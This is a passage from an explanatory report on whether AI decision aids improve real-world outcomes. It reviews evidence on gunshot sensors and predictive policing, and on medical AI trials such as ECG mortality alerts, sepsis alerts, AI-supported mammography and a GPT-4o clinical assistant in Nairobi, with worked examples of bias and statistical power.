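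Other studies are mixed but mostly negative. A Wikipedia-style article on doc.surf describes a 2021 study in the *Journal of Urban Health* that covered 17 years and found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. It also describes a study of St. Louis County, Missouri, by New York University's Policing Project, which found a significant drop in gun violence. The Policing Project disclosed in the study that it had received unrestricted funding from ShotSpotter, which is a reason for caution but doesn't prove the result wrong.

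### The vendor's reply

SoundThinking, which sells ShotSpotter, quotes the findings about speed and evidence in its favour. Its *Dr. Eric Piza Research on ShotSpotter* adds that officers who arrive sooner, at a more exact location, can give first aid and save lives, a benefit that counting shootings would not measure.

Gunshot sensors could, in principle, save lives by getting help to victims faster. The right measure of that benefit is the share of gunshot victims who die, rather than the number of people shot, because a sensor can't stop a bullet that has already been fired. If faster help saved many lives, fatal shootings would fall and non-fatal ones would rise by the same number. The Chicago study found neither change, but it could easily have missed a small benefit. Suppose that 500 people a year are shot in the areas with sensors and 100 of them die. If faster help saved five of those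 100, chance variation of about ten deaths a year would hide the gain, although saving five lives might well justify the cost.

To test this, a city would need to link each alert to the hospital records of the person shot, then compare deaths among victims the sensors helped police find with deaths among similar victims elsewhere. The sensors would help little when someone called an ambulance at once. People shot at night with nobody around are the most likely to benefit, and an evaluator could look at them separately.

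### Slower answers to everyone else

While officers respond to a ShotSpotter alert, they can't answer other calls. Topper and Ferrazares (2024), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, measured the effect in Chicago by comparing districts that already had ShotSpotter with districts that did not have it yet. Once a district had the sensors, the time from a 911 call to dispatch rose 23%, and the time from the call to officers' arrival rose 13%. Calls also became less likely to end in an arrest. The *Journal of Human Resources* published a revised version of the paper in July 2026.

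*Will Chicago Learn From Its Past Mistakes With ShotSpotter?* (Vogel, 2024) reports delays of about one minute in dispatch and nearly two in arrival. Vogel presents them as slow responses to possible shootings picked up by the sensors, but Topper and Ferrazares measured responses to 911 calls. Officers in Chicago appear to get to gunfire faster and to other emergencies later.

Response times to ShotSpotter alerts show only the gain. People who reported break-ins, fights and car crashes waited two minutes longer, and counts of alerts don't include those delays. It is unknown whether the delays did them much harm, but the fall in arrests suggests they sometimes mattered, since a burglar has more time to leave.

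Chicago decided to cancel its contract for gunshot sensors. Writing in Vital City, Piza argued that the research supported the decision, whatever the politics behind it. That seems right if the aim was to reduce shootings, which is the reason cities usually give for buying the sensors. A city that wanted to collect more shell casings, or that had officers to spare, could reasonably decide otherwise.

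### Stops as a cost

Police tools can also harm people by sending officers to stop them without good reason. The trials of place forecasts mostly did not measure this harm. The Los Angeles and Philadelphia researchers reported crimes and patrol time. In Shreveport, the police listed more "field interviews" (stopping people to question them) among the programme's intended results, so an extra stop of an innocent resident counted as progress. Officers there believed the patrols had improved relations with residents, who had begun to wave at patrol cars and offer more tips, but RAND did not survey the residents.

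In the year after Chicago's list came out, 29 of the 426 people on it were shot or killed, or were arrested for a shooting or murder, so about 93% had no recorded part in gun violence. Yet officers recorded at least one contact with 77% of the people on the list, who were about 50% more likely to have a recorded contact than the comparison group. Some of that difference may be better record-keeping, because commanders had told officers to make contact. Saunders and colleagues note that no court had reviewed the use of predictions to single out members of the public for extra police attention.

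Gunshot sensors raise a concern about how police treat people near an alert. American police may briefly stop someone only if they have reasonable suspicion. *Bang!*, a law article on ShotSpotter, argues that officers increasingly use alerts to create suspicion "where it does not exist". A man walking home may have done nothing to attract attention except pass a place where a microphone picked up a loud noise.

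An evaluator could count these stops in the same way as shootings. Police would record every stop that follows an alert, the reason for it, and whether officers found a gun. Comparing areas before and after the sensors were installed would show how many more people police stopped without finding a gun. In Kansas City, officers classed more reports of gunfire as unfounded in the area with sensors than in the comparison group, so that number could be substantial there even though officers were recovering more evidence.

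## How many medical AI tools have been tested on patient outcomes?

Public records show that very few medical AI tools have been tested on patient outcomes. Medical researchers have run far more randomised trials of decision aids than police forces or armies have. But most of the medical trials measure whether a tool finds more disease or changes what doctors do, and end before anyone learns whether patients got healthier.

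### Three of 1,357

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) is the widest count, covering every device using AI that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by 5 December 2025. The researchers could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a prospective trial registered on ClinicalTrials.gov. Of those, 12 had posted results there, 12 had a peer-reviewed publication, and three had a study of patient-centred outcomes.

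Abulibdeh and colleagues classified each trial by its primary endpoint, the result it was mainly designed to measure. Deaths, strokes, readmissions, quality of life and the ability to manage daily tasks counted as patient-centred. The primary endpoint was accuracy or another surrogate in 28 of the 34 trials, a process measure in three, and a patient-centred outcome in three. Under this classification, the Houston stroke trial would count as a process study because it was designed around treatment times, even though it also recorded disability at 90 days.

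To match devices to trials, the researchers searched an index of medical papers for product and maker names together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also used software to pull trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary page for each device, then looked for papers that cited those numbers.

This method will miss some trials. A company's summary describes the evidence it had when it applied, so a trial that began later would usually not appear there. The search could also miss a paper that describes "a deep learning algorithm" without naming the product. Some summaries were not available in full, and the count leaves out studies that companies did not make public. None of the 34 trials is listed as taking place solely in one country outside the United States, which suggests that the method misses trials abroad. The count also excludes tools that hospitals build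 for their own use, unless the FDA has authorised them.

Three is therefore a minimum, but even ten times that number would be only about 2% of the devices. The figure of 34 may be slightly too high, since the researchers' own table lists four of the "prospective" trials as retrospective.

Much of the gap is in radiology, which has 1,059 of the devices and only three of the trials. The other 298 devices have 31 trials, or about one for every ten. The study did not sort devices by risk, so a program that measures an organ on a scan counts the same as one that recommends a treatment, even though few people would ask for a mortality trial of the first. It also had no comparison group of non-AI devices, so it does not show that AI is tested less than other medical equipment.

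The number of devices is growing much faster than the number of trials. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports 331 authorisations in 2025, almost ten times the total number of devices that Abulibdeh and colleagues could link to a trial.

### What studies measure

Reviews that start from published studies rather than a list of products can include foreign and hospital-built tools, but they still find few measurements of patients' health.

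| Review | Studies | Accuracy or detection only | Process, decisions or care | Patients' health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abulibdeh and colleagues (US-authorised devices) | 34 | 28 (includes other surrogates) | 3 | 3 |
| Wadie and colleagues (imaging at the point of care) | 20 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| Ocker-Serger and colleagues (skin cancer) | 33, after excluding 389 | 389 excluded | 28 | 5, of which 4 only predicted patients' prospects |
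| Han and colleagues (randomised trials to 2023) | 86 | 46 | 25 | 15 (behaviour or symptoms) |

The categories differ between reviews, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

*AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, Zakher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of AI tools that read images taken where the patient is, such as X-rays taken in a van or photographs taken with a phone. None of the studies measured patient outcomes. Three reported only accuracy, 13 went no further than process measures such as time to diagnosis, and four recorded what clinicians did in response.

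In one of these studies, at township health centres in China, the software found 70 of 76 people with tuberculosis, while local radiologists found 25. The software also raised 198 false alarms, compared with 25 from the radiologists. The benefit could be large if the 45 extra patients received treatment they would otherwise have missed, but the study did not measure whether they recovered. Wadie and colleagues rated the study at very high risk of bias.

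Wadie and colleagues note that three studies, which enrolled 30,405, 25,598 and 5,740 people, could feasibly have tracked patient outcomes. Together they account for more than three-quarters of everyone in the review. But following these people up would not have shown whether the software improved their outcomes, because a study that only checks software against a reference test has no comparison group cared for without it.

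Most research on AI for skin cancer measures only accuracy. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* (Ocker-Serger, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026) excluded 389 papers because they reported only technical performance. Of the 33 studies it kept, 28 measured things like doctors' confidence, workflow and user acceptance. The other five were classed as clinical or prognostic, but four of those tested whether AI could predict how a patient's cancer would develop.

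In the remaining study, doctors using AI assistance removed 84 of 190 harmless moles instead of 104 and still caught every melanoma. This is a change in treatment rather than in health, but it comes close to an outcome because patients avoided 20 unnecessary removals.

Heart medicine seems to do better at testing AI tools on patient outcomes. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a 2025 review, covers outcomes such as deaths and hospital admissions. But none of its trials asked patients to report on their own health, so they provide little evidence about how patients feel.

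### Why most trials can be positive

Trials of medical AI usually succeed on their chosen measures. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found that 70 of 86 trials (81%) had a favourable result on their primary endpoint. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, found that 40 of 54 trials (74%) were positive, though this figure is approximate because some of their subgroup tallies do not add up.

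A trial is positive if the tool improves whatever the trial set out to measure, so we can have these results and still know little about health. Software that highlights polyps on a screen during a colonoscopy should help doctors find more polyps, and trials mostly confirm that it does. Of Han and colleagues' 86 trials, 37 were in gastroenterology, and all but one of those measured detection or diagnostic performance. They also cite a review of 21 colonoscopy trials in which AI helped doctors find more polyps but not significantly more advanced adenomas, the growths that matter most clinically.

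Reviews put the share of trials with clinical or patient outcomes anywhere from 9% to 94%, and much of that gap comes from how they define those outcomes. In an earlier review, *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care* (2022), Plana, Shung and colleagues classed 34 of 41 trials (83%) as using clinical outcome measures, but many of those trials counted polyps. Ceccarelli and colleagues found at least one clinical outcome in 51 of 54 trials (94%), using a definition that includes diagnostic accuracy and whether patients stick to their treatment. They even classed the Copenhagen emergency-call trial under clinical outcomes, though its primary endpoint was whether dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest. Abulibdeh and colleagues used a stricter definition and found that 9% of trials in a different set measured patient outcomes.

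Ceccarelli and colleagues acknowledge that several of their positive results are based on process or engagement measures. In one positive trial, for example, older people with chronic pain engaged more often with a voice assistant when it offered personalised morning routines (74% versus 58%). Higher engagement alone doesn't show that their pain decreased, although using a helpful assistant more may well reduce pain.

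Trials of medical AI tools tend to be small and short. The median trial had 294 participants in Plana and colleagues' review and 359 in Han and colleagues'. Ceccarelli and colleagues reviewed 54 trials with a median follow-up of about 12 weeks, and rated only 16 at low risk of bias. Chatbot trials showed the most consistent benefits, but they often relied on what patients reported about themselves.

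Selective publication may further raise the share of positive results among published trials. Han and colleagues cite a search that found 627 registered trials of AI-enabled technology, of which only nine were readily identifiable as published. Many of the others were probably still running, so the search doesn't show how many results were withheld. But selective publication can have a large effect. Suppose that 200 trials finish and half are positive. If researchers publish 90 of the 100 positive trials and 25 of the 100 others, 78% of published trials are positive, compared with 50% of all finished trials.

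A positive trial can still show that a tool works in ordinary care and that clinicians use it, which laboratory accuracy tests cannot. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, concludes that these systems demonstrably change what clinicians do, but that the evidence that they change patient outcomes is "considerably thinner".

### A strong result with no patients at risk

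The tests of medical AI that get the most attention measure diagnostic skill and are the furthest from measuring patients' health. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests, debate the possibilities and settle on a diagnosis. The hardest cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, a 2025 account of an earlier version, describes a set of 304 cases from the journal.

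According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system got 83% of the very hard cases right, against 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%. The task is more realistic than a multiple-choice exam because the system has to decide what to ask and which tests are worth their cost. The results are good evidence that AI can reason through difficult diagnoses better than a generalist working alone.

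Microsoft's comparison of its AI system with doctors on complex cases is much weaker evidence about patient outcomes than about diagnostic accuracy. Such cases normally go to specialists or teams of doctors, who were not part of the comparison (Сизов, 2026, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*). A patient whose first doctor is stumped often gets the right diagnosis later. The system's benefit would be the weeks of illness and needless tests it prevented in the meantime. That benefit could be considerable, but the gap of 47 percentage points does not measure it.

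Every journal case has a diagnosis to find, so the score can't show how often the system would pursue a rare disease in someone with a minor illness, who might then have an unnecessary biopsy. In a simulation, a wrong test adds to the estimated cost but doesn't harm a patient.

The study also compared the system with doctors, which does not show whether doctors would make better decisions using it. The Copenhagen model, for instance, outperformed the dispatchers without significantly improving their performance. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish the system's effect on patient outcomes and that a hospital study is planned.

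Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes how researchers at Harvard Medical School and a Boston hospital tested an OpenAI model. Some of the tests used the records of real emergency patients. The model often outperformed doctors. In one case it correctly suspected that a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained the symptoms. But the hospital had already treated these patients, so the model's answers could not affect their outcomes.

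### Why studies stop before patient outcomes

Companies have little reason to test whether their products help patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors value a start-up mainly on whether it has regulatory clearance, and that insurers pay for cleared devices even without evidence that patients benefit. Companies bring most devices to market by showing that they are similar to an existing product, which usually requires no new trial. A trial of patient outcomes would therefore add expense and delay, and might show that the product doesn't help. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials in the count.

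Some outcomes take years to appear. A polyp may take a decade or more to become cancer, so a trial that follows patients for 12 weeks can count polyps but not cancers prevented. Because software changes quickly, the company may no longer sell the tested version by the time a longer trial ends. MAI-DxO could have this problem because much of its gain came from the underlying models, according to Сизов, and companies replace those models often.

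Serious events are also rare, even in large studies. Of the 25,598 people screened in vans in India, about 1,000 (4%) had tuberculosis. Software that improves detection can save lives only among those 1,000, most of whom would probably survive or be diagnosed anyway. Accuracy is far easier to measure, since every person screened provides evidence on the day of the scan.

Outcome trials are also harder to organise than accuracy studies, which can often use a set of stored images. Researchers have to fit the tool into the daily work of several hospitals, train staff, and link records kept in different formats.

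Demanding a large outcome trial for every tool would be unreasonable. Plana and colleagues call it impractical to run a randomised trial of each version of an algorithm, and suggest one baseline trial to show that a tool is useful, followed by local checks as its use spreads. Accuracy and safety checks may be enough for software that only helps staff find the same disease sooner or more cheaply, if earlier trials have shown that treating that disease works.

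That reasoning is riskier when a tool finds additional cases. The extra polyps that AI detects may be smaller and less dangerous than those in the trials that established the value of removing polyps, so patients would undergo extra procedures with less to gain. The extra tuberculosis cases in China look more promising, because untreated tuberculosis is contagious and often fatal. Still, people whose mild cases are found by screening may benefit less from treatment than people who came to a clinic coughing.

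## Did patients do better in the trials that measured outcomes?

Patients did better in a few of these trials, most clearly in one from Taiwan, where software warned doctors about hospital patients at high risk of death. In most of the others, care improved but patients' health did not measurably change, often because the trial was too small to detect a realistic gain. Two much-cited studies of sepsis alerts reported fewer deaths, but neither was a randomised trial.

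| Tool | Comparison | People analysed | Outcome | Difference | Range the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-tracing alert, Taiwan | Patients randomised to the alert or usual care | 15,965 | Deaths within 90 days | 17% lower | 30% lower to 1% lower |
| TREWS sepsis alert, US | Prompt responses to the alert against slower ones | 6,877 | Deaths in hospital | 3.3 points lower | 5.1 to 1.7 points lower |
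| COMPOSER sepsis alert, US | After the launch against a forecast from earlier data | 6,217 | Deaths in hospital | 1.9 points lower | 3.5 to 0.3 points lower |
| AI support for reading mammograms, Sweden | Women randomised to AI-supported or standard reading | 105,915 | Cancers that appeared between screenings | 12% lower | 35% lower to 18% higher |
| Language-model assistant, Kenya | Clinicians randomised to have the tool or not | 9,347 | Treatment failure within 14 days | Odds 23% lower after adjustment | 45% lower to 8% higher |

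### An alert on heart tracings

In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a model that estimates a patient's risk of death from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They randomised 15,965 patients in the care of 39 doctors. In the alert group, each patient's doctor received the AI's report, plus a warning if the patient's score was above the 95th percentile for the wider population. About one in ten patients in the emergency and inpatient departments scored that high.

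Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group and 4.3% of the usual-care group had died, which is about one fewer death for every 140 patients in the alert group. Eric Topol had just reviewed 88 randomised trials of medical AI in *When medical AI is lifesaving* and found none with death as the primary endpoint, so this trial was the first to use it.

The evidence is good but not overwhelming. If the two groups were about equal in size, the alert group had roughly 56 fewer deaths, and about ten more deaths in that group would probably have made the result statistically insignificant. Doctors knew which patients had alerts, but that matters little because death can't be misjudged. The same doctors treated both groups, so what they learned from the alerts may also have helped the usual-care patients and made the benefit look smaller than it was. Many of the researchers may profit if hospitals outside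 Taiwan's military system use the software.

The benefit was concentrated among patients with high-risk tracings, as it should be if the alert caused it. Their risk of death was 31% lower with the alert, and they received more intensive care. Their rate of death from heart disease was 0.2%, compared with 2.4% under usual care. Taken at face value, that would be about 17 fewer cardiac deaths, less than a third of the overall gap in deaths. The rest would have to come from other causes, which is plausible because a high-risk tracing also predicted deaths from sepsis and cancer in the usual-care group. Lin and colleagues accept that they don't fully know how the alert saved lives.

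The alert probably worked partly because it identified a particular patient in danger to a doctor who could order tests, call a specialist or move the patient to intensive care. In Chicago, police commanders received a list of people at risk with no guidance on what to do about them. In Copenhagen, the alerts mostly concerned calls that dispatchers already suspected were cardiac arrests.

Some alerts also recommend an action. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* describes one from an American trial of software that looks for a weak heart, which pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. If a patient's heart tracing looked suspicious, their clinician got an email suggesting an ultrasound scan of the heart. Clinicians who neither ordered the scan nor explained why not got another email. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials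 Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, 49.6% of patients with a suspicious tracing had the scan, compared with 38.1% under usual care. Among all 22,641 patients, 2.1% were newly diagnosed with a weak heart when clinicians got the alerts, compared with 1.6% under usual care.

However, getting doctors to act does not guarantee a better outcome. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* describes a similar Taiwanese trial of 13,631 hospital patients, in which the alert also increased diagnoses of a weak heart. The 30-day death rates were 4.3% with the alert and 4.5% without it, which is no clear difference. Thirty days is probably too short to show a benefit, because drugs for a weak heart work over months and years. The trial was also flawed because the researchers allocated patients by record number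 and changed the definition of the primary outcome.

### Sepsis alerts and the problem of prompt responders

The two sepsis studies with the largest claims appear in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the 2026 review that found little evidence of benefit to patients. In the first, a system called TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) monitored 590,736 patients at five American hospitals and asked staff to confirm each alert. The researchers analysed 6,877 patients whose sepsis the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. The in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest, after adjustment for recorded differences between the two groups.

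This comparison cannot show that the tool saved lives, because both groups had the tool. Patients did better when staff responded promptly, but staff may respond promptly for reasons that also help patients survive. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, while the other 400 have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Staff promptly confirm the alert for 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones, and prompt confirmation has no effect on survival. Even so, 12.5% of the patients with prompt confirmation would die, compared with about 16.7% of the rest.

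| | Obvious cases | Confusing cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt response | 480 | 160 | 80 | 12.5% |
| Slow response | 120 | 240 | 60 | 16.7% |

The death rate is 4.2 points lower among patients with a prompt response, even though the response saved nobody. Statistical adjustment can remove this bias only to the extent that the records show what made a case confusing. Staffing can cause the same bias, because a ward with enough nurses does everything sooner, including confirming alerts. The review rated the study at serious risk of bias for these reasons.

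The second study concerns COMPOSER, a deep-learning model that alerted nurses in two American emergency departments. Among 6,217 patients with sepsis, the death rate after the launch was 1.9 percentage points lower than a statistical model predicted from the earlier period, a relative fall of 17%. Staff also completed the recommended set of sepsis tests and treatments more often, by five percentage points. The prediction accounted for the season, the long-term trend, the number of patients and how ill they were. But the study had no comparison hospital over the same months, so if the departments hired staff or ran a sepsis campaign at the time of the launch, the improvement could be wrongly attributed to the alert.

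An alert may also change who is diagnosed with sepsis. If 110 of 1,000 sepsis patients die, the death rate is 11%. If the alert prompts doctors to test more people and they find another 200 patients with mild sepsis, all of whom survive, the rate falls to 9.2% even though the number of deaths is the same. The COMPOSER study adjusted for patients' organ damage, which would correct for some of this effect. Evaluators can guard against it more directly by counting deaths among everyone who comes to the emergency department with signs of infection, whatever the eventual diagnosis.

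In the COMPOSER study, antibiotics came sooner only when nurses responded to the alert by saying they would notify a doctor immediately. That fits the idea that an alert works through what people do next. But the same objection applies here as to the TREWS result, because nurses presumably call a doctor fastest about the patients who look sickest, who would get antibiotics quickly anyway.

A third American study, of an alert for general deterioration, had a better comparison. A health system switched on the alert at 19 hospitals at different times. Nurses at a remote centre checked the hourly risk scores and called the hospital's emergency team when necessary. The researchers compared 15,487 hospital stays that triggered the alert with 28,462 that would have triggered it at hospitals that did not have it yet. Deaths within 30 days were 16% lower with the programme. Because the start dates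 were staggered, a general improvement in care would not explain the gap, but hospitals that were ready for the programme early may have been better run. The programme included the nurses, so the study does not show what effect the software would have had alone.

The review includes only two randomised trials of sepsis alerts. In an American trial with 598 emergency patients, a warning to the clinician and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, a median of 24.1 days against 22.5. This is a patient outcome that reflects both survival and earlier discharge. It is the best evidence here that a sepsis alert helps patients, though it comes from a single hospital. The pharmacist may have mattered as much as the model, since messaging the person who prepares the drug removes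 a step between the alert and the treatment.

In the other trial, at a Thai hospital, researchers randomised shifts and showed a sepsis alert on a shared screen. The share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, although the median time to antibiotics fell by only four minutes. With 574 patients, the trial was far too small to show whether a four-minute difference affects survival.

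### Breast screening: from cancers found to cancers missed

Breast screening is the clearest example of how researchers can follow an AI tool from its output to patients' outcomes. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomised women to this standard double reading or to AI-supported reading, in which the AI sent some mammograms to one radiologist and others to two. The AI also marked suspicious areas.

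The first results concerned output and safety. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an interim analysis of 80,033 women that found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was good evidence that the AI was not causing radiologists to miss more cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a later analysis that found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without it, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

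Finding more cancers does not always help patients. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and women treated for them have surgery or radiotherapy they did not need. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which appear between a clear screening and the next one due, either because screening missed them or because they grew quickly afterwards. Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous, so fewer of them would be a better sign than more detections.

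Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final result for about 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cancers against 93, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI was not much worse, and decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The data ruled out an increase of more than 18%, so the trial narrowly met its target.

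This is strong evidence that the programme saved radiologists' time without harming women. The evidence that women did better is weaker. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but the researchers present these comparisons as descriptive.

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. This statistic can mislead, because detecting harmless cancers raises it too. If AI had found its extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

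For each interval cancer that the AI seems to have prevented, it found nearly seven extra cancers at screening. Some of the others would presumably have been found at the next screening, so the women got treatment earlier, but others might never have caused trouble. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks the extra cancers suggest a benefit, because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Such cancers are easier to cure, but a harmless cancer would often look the same. The next round of screening, two years later, should help show whether AI mainly found cancers early, because fewer should then turn up in the same women.

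### Colonoscopy has stopped at polyps

*Augmentation or erosion?* lists colonoscopy and breast screening among the areas where there is the strongest evidence that AI helps with spotting something in an image. But the colonoscopy trials only measured how well doctors found polyps. Han and colleagues note that doctors using AI did not find significantly more of the advanced growths that matter most, so it remains unclear whether patients develop fewer cancers.

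The colonoscopy equivalent of MASAI's final analysis would count bowel cancers in the years after the procedure. If three patients in 1,000 would otherwise develop bowel cancer within five years, and AI prevents a quarter of those cases, a trial would need roughly 146,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. Researchers would also have to count harms, since doctors remove the extra polyps AI finds, which occasionally causes bleeding, and may call patients back sooner for another colonoscopy.

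### A language model in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most clinicians are clinical officers with three years of academic training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o language model at several points in a visit. It then shows a green signal if there are no concerns, a yellow one if there is advice the clinician may want to look at, or a red one with a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

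*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Doctors from outside Penda rated the records of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, which makes the model it uses.

Recovery barely differed between the two groups. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Penda also got no answer from about 60% of patients, and those who felt worst may have been either more or less likely than others to answer the phone.

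Judging from the published figures, raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. But about 96% of the patients who answered felt better within eight days. Most primary care patients either have illnesses that clear up by themselves or get adequate treatment despite an error. Reducing errors may still prevent serious harm in a few patients, but it can do little to improve the average patient's recovery in a week.

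The fall in errors may also be partly due to fuller notes rather than better care. Raters saw only the records, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study. A clinician who asked about a symptom but didn't record it would appear to have made an error, and the tool prompted clinicians to record it. The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error.

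Asking patients is an imperfect solution. Patients who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% vs. 12.3%). People who expect an antibiotic may go to another clinic if they don't get one. A tool that stopped needless prescriptions could therefore improve patients' care while making them less satisfied.

Two deaths in the study show how a correct warning can fail to change the outcome. A young adult with chest pain and a racing heart died after seeing a clinician who did not have the tool. The software was running in the background and raised several red alerts, but the clinician could not see them. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died early in the rollout, when red alerts did not appear reliably. The model had recommended giving oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician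 saw the advice. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable.

A randomised trial followed within months. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. The staff who made the follow-up calls did not know which group a patient was in, and they reached nearly everybody, which fixes the largest weakness of the earlier study.

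Treatment failed for 102 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions because the trial randomised officers, not clinics, so the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. For example, the Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 in the AI group and 585 in the other. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics. The adjusted figure is more trustworthy, and the estimate favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, but it is still compatible with no benefit.

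The trial had little chance of detecting a realistic benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. If the tool cuts treatment errors by 13%, as the earlier study suggested, failures would fall only from 2% to about 1.7%, even if every failure came from such an error. Detecting that drop would take roughly 85,000 patients, and more because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial designed around hospital admissions and deaths would need more than 100,000 patients.

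The trial also shows that the results chain weakens when clinicians respond to the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%, and the panel thought that 72% of their responses were not clinically justified. Many clinicians were probably ignoring or only partly following good advice. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, which may give better advice, but they won't help much if clinicians respond in the same way.

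The AI group did better on some intermediate measures. Reviewers rated its diagnoses and treatment plans higher, and antibiotic spending was about 15 US cents lower per patient, while the model cost about four cents. The researchers made the cost comparison after seeing the data and left out other costs of running the system, so it is only suggestive.

Other randomised trials of language models provide less evidence about patients' health. In an American trial that the internal medicine review describes, 50 doctors worked through standardised cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those who couldn't scored 74%, which was not a clear difference. In a 2026 trial of 107 patients with a suspected inherited heart disease, specialists preferred the assessments cardiologists made with a language model's help 46.7% of the time, and those made without it 32.7% of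 the time. The trial's main measure was the specialists' preference, though better assessments may well lead to better treatment.

### Do clinicians learn from the tool or come to depend on it?

Agweyu and colleagues warn that relying on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills. An ordinary trial cannot detect this, because it compares clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who never had it. The loss would appear only when clinicians who had used the tool work without it, for instance during a power cut or after moving to a clinic that doesn't have it.

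Whether such a loss matters depends on how often the tool is available. For example, a doctor might find a disease in 30 of every 100 patients unaided and in 36 with a tool, but in only 25 unaided after a year of using it. A trial would measure the gain of six but not the loss of five. Patients would still benefit overall if the tool ran for more than about 45% of visits, but would be worse off if it ran for fewer.

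There is some evidence that clinicians at the Penda clinics learned from using AI Consult. Over the study, the share of visits in which the tool's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the signals, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those who couldn't. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. They may also have learned what to record in the notes to avoid a red signal, since a missing temperature or pulse is enough to trigger one. Because the tool was still on, these results don't show how clinicians would work without it. Penda could find out by switching the signals off on randomly chosen days and having outside doctors rate those visits.

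### What the pooled reviews add

Four reviews from 2026 pool or compare trials in different parts of medicine, but some trials appear in more than one review. The Taiwanese trial that reduced deaths is in both the cardiovascular and the internal medicine reviews, and the American trial with emails about heart scans is also in the primary care review. This overlap makes agreement between the reviews weaker evidence than it looks.

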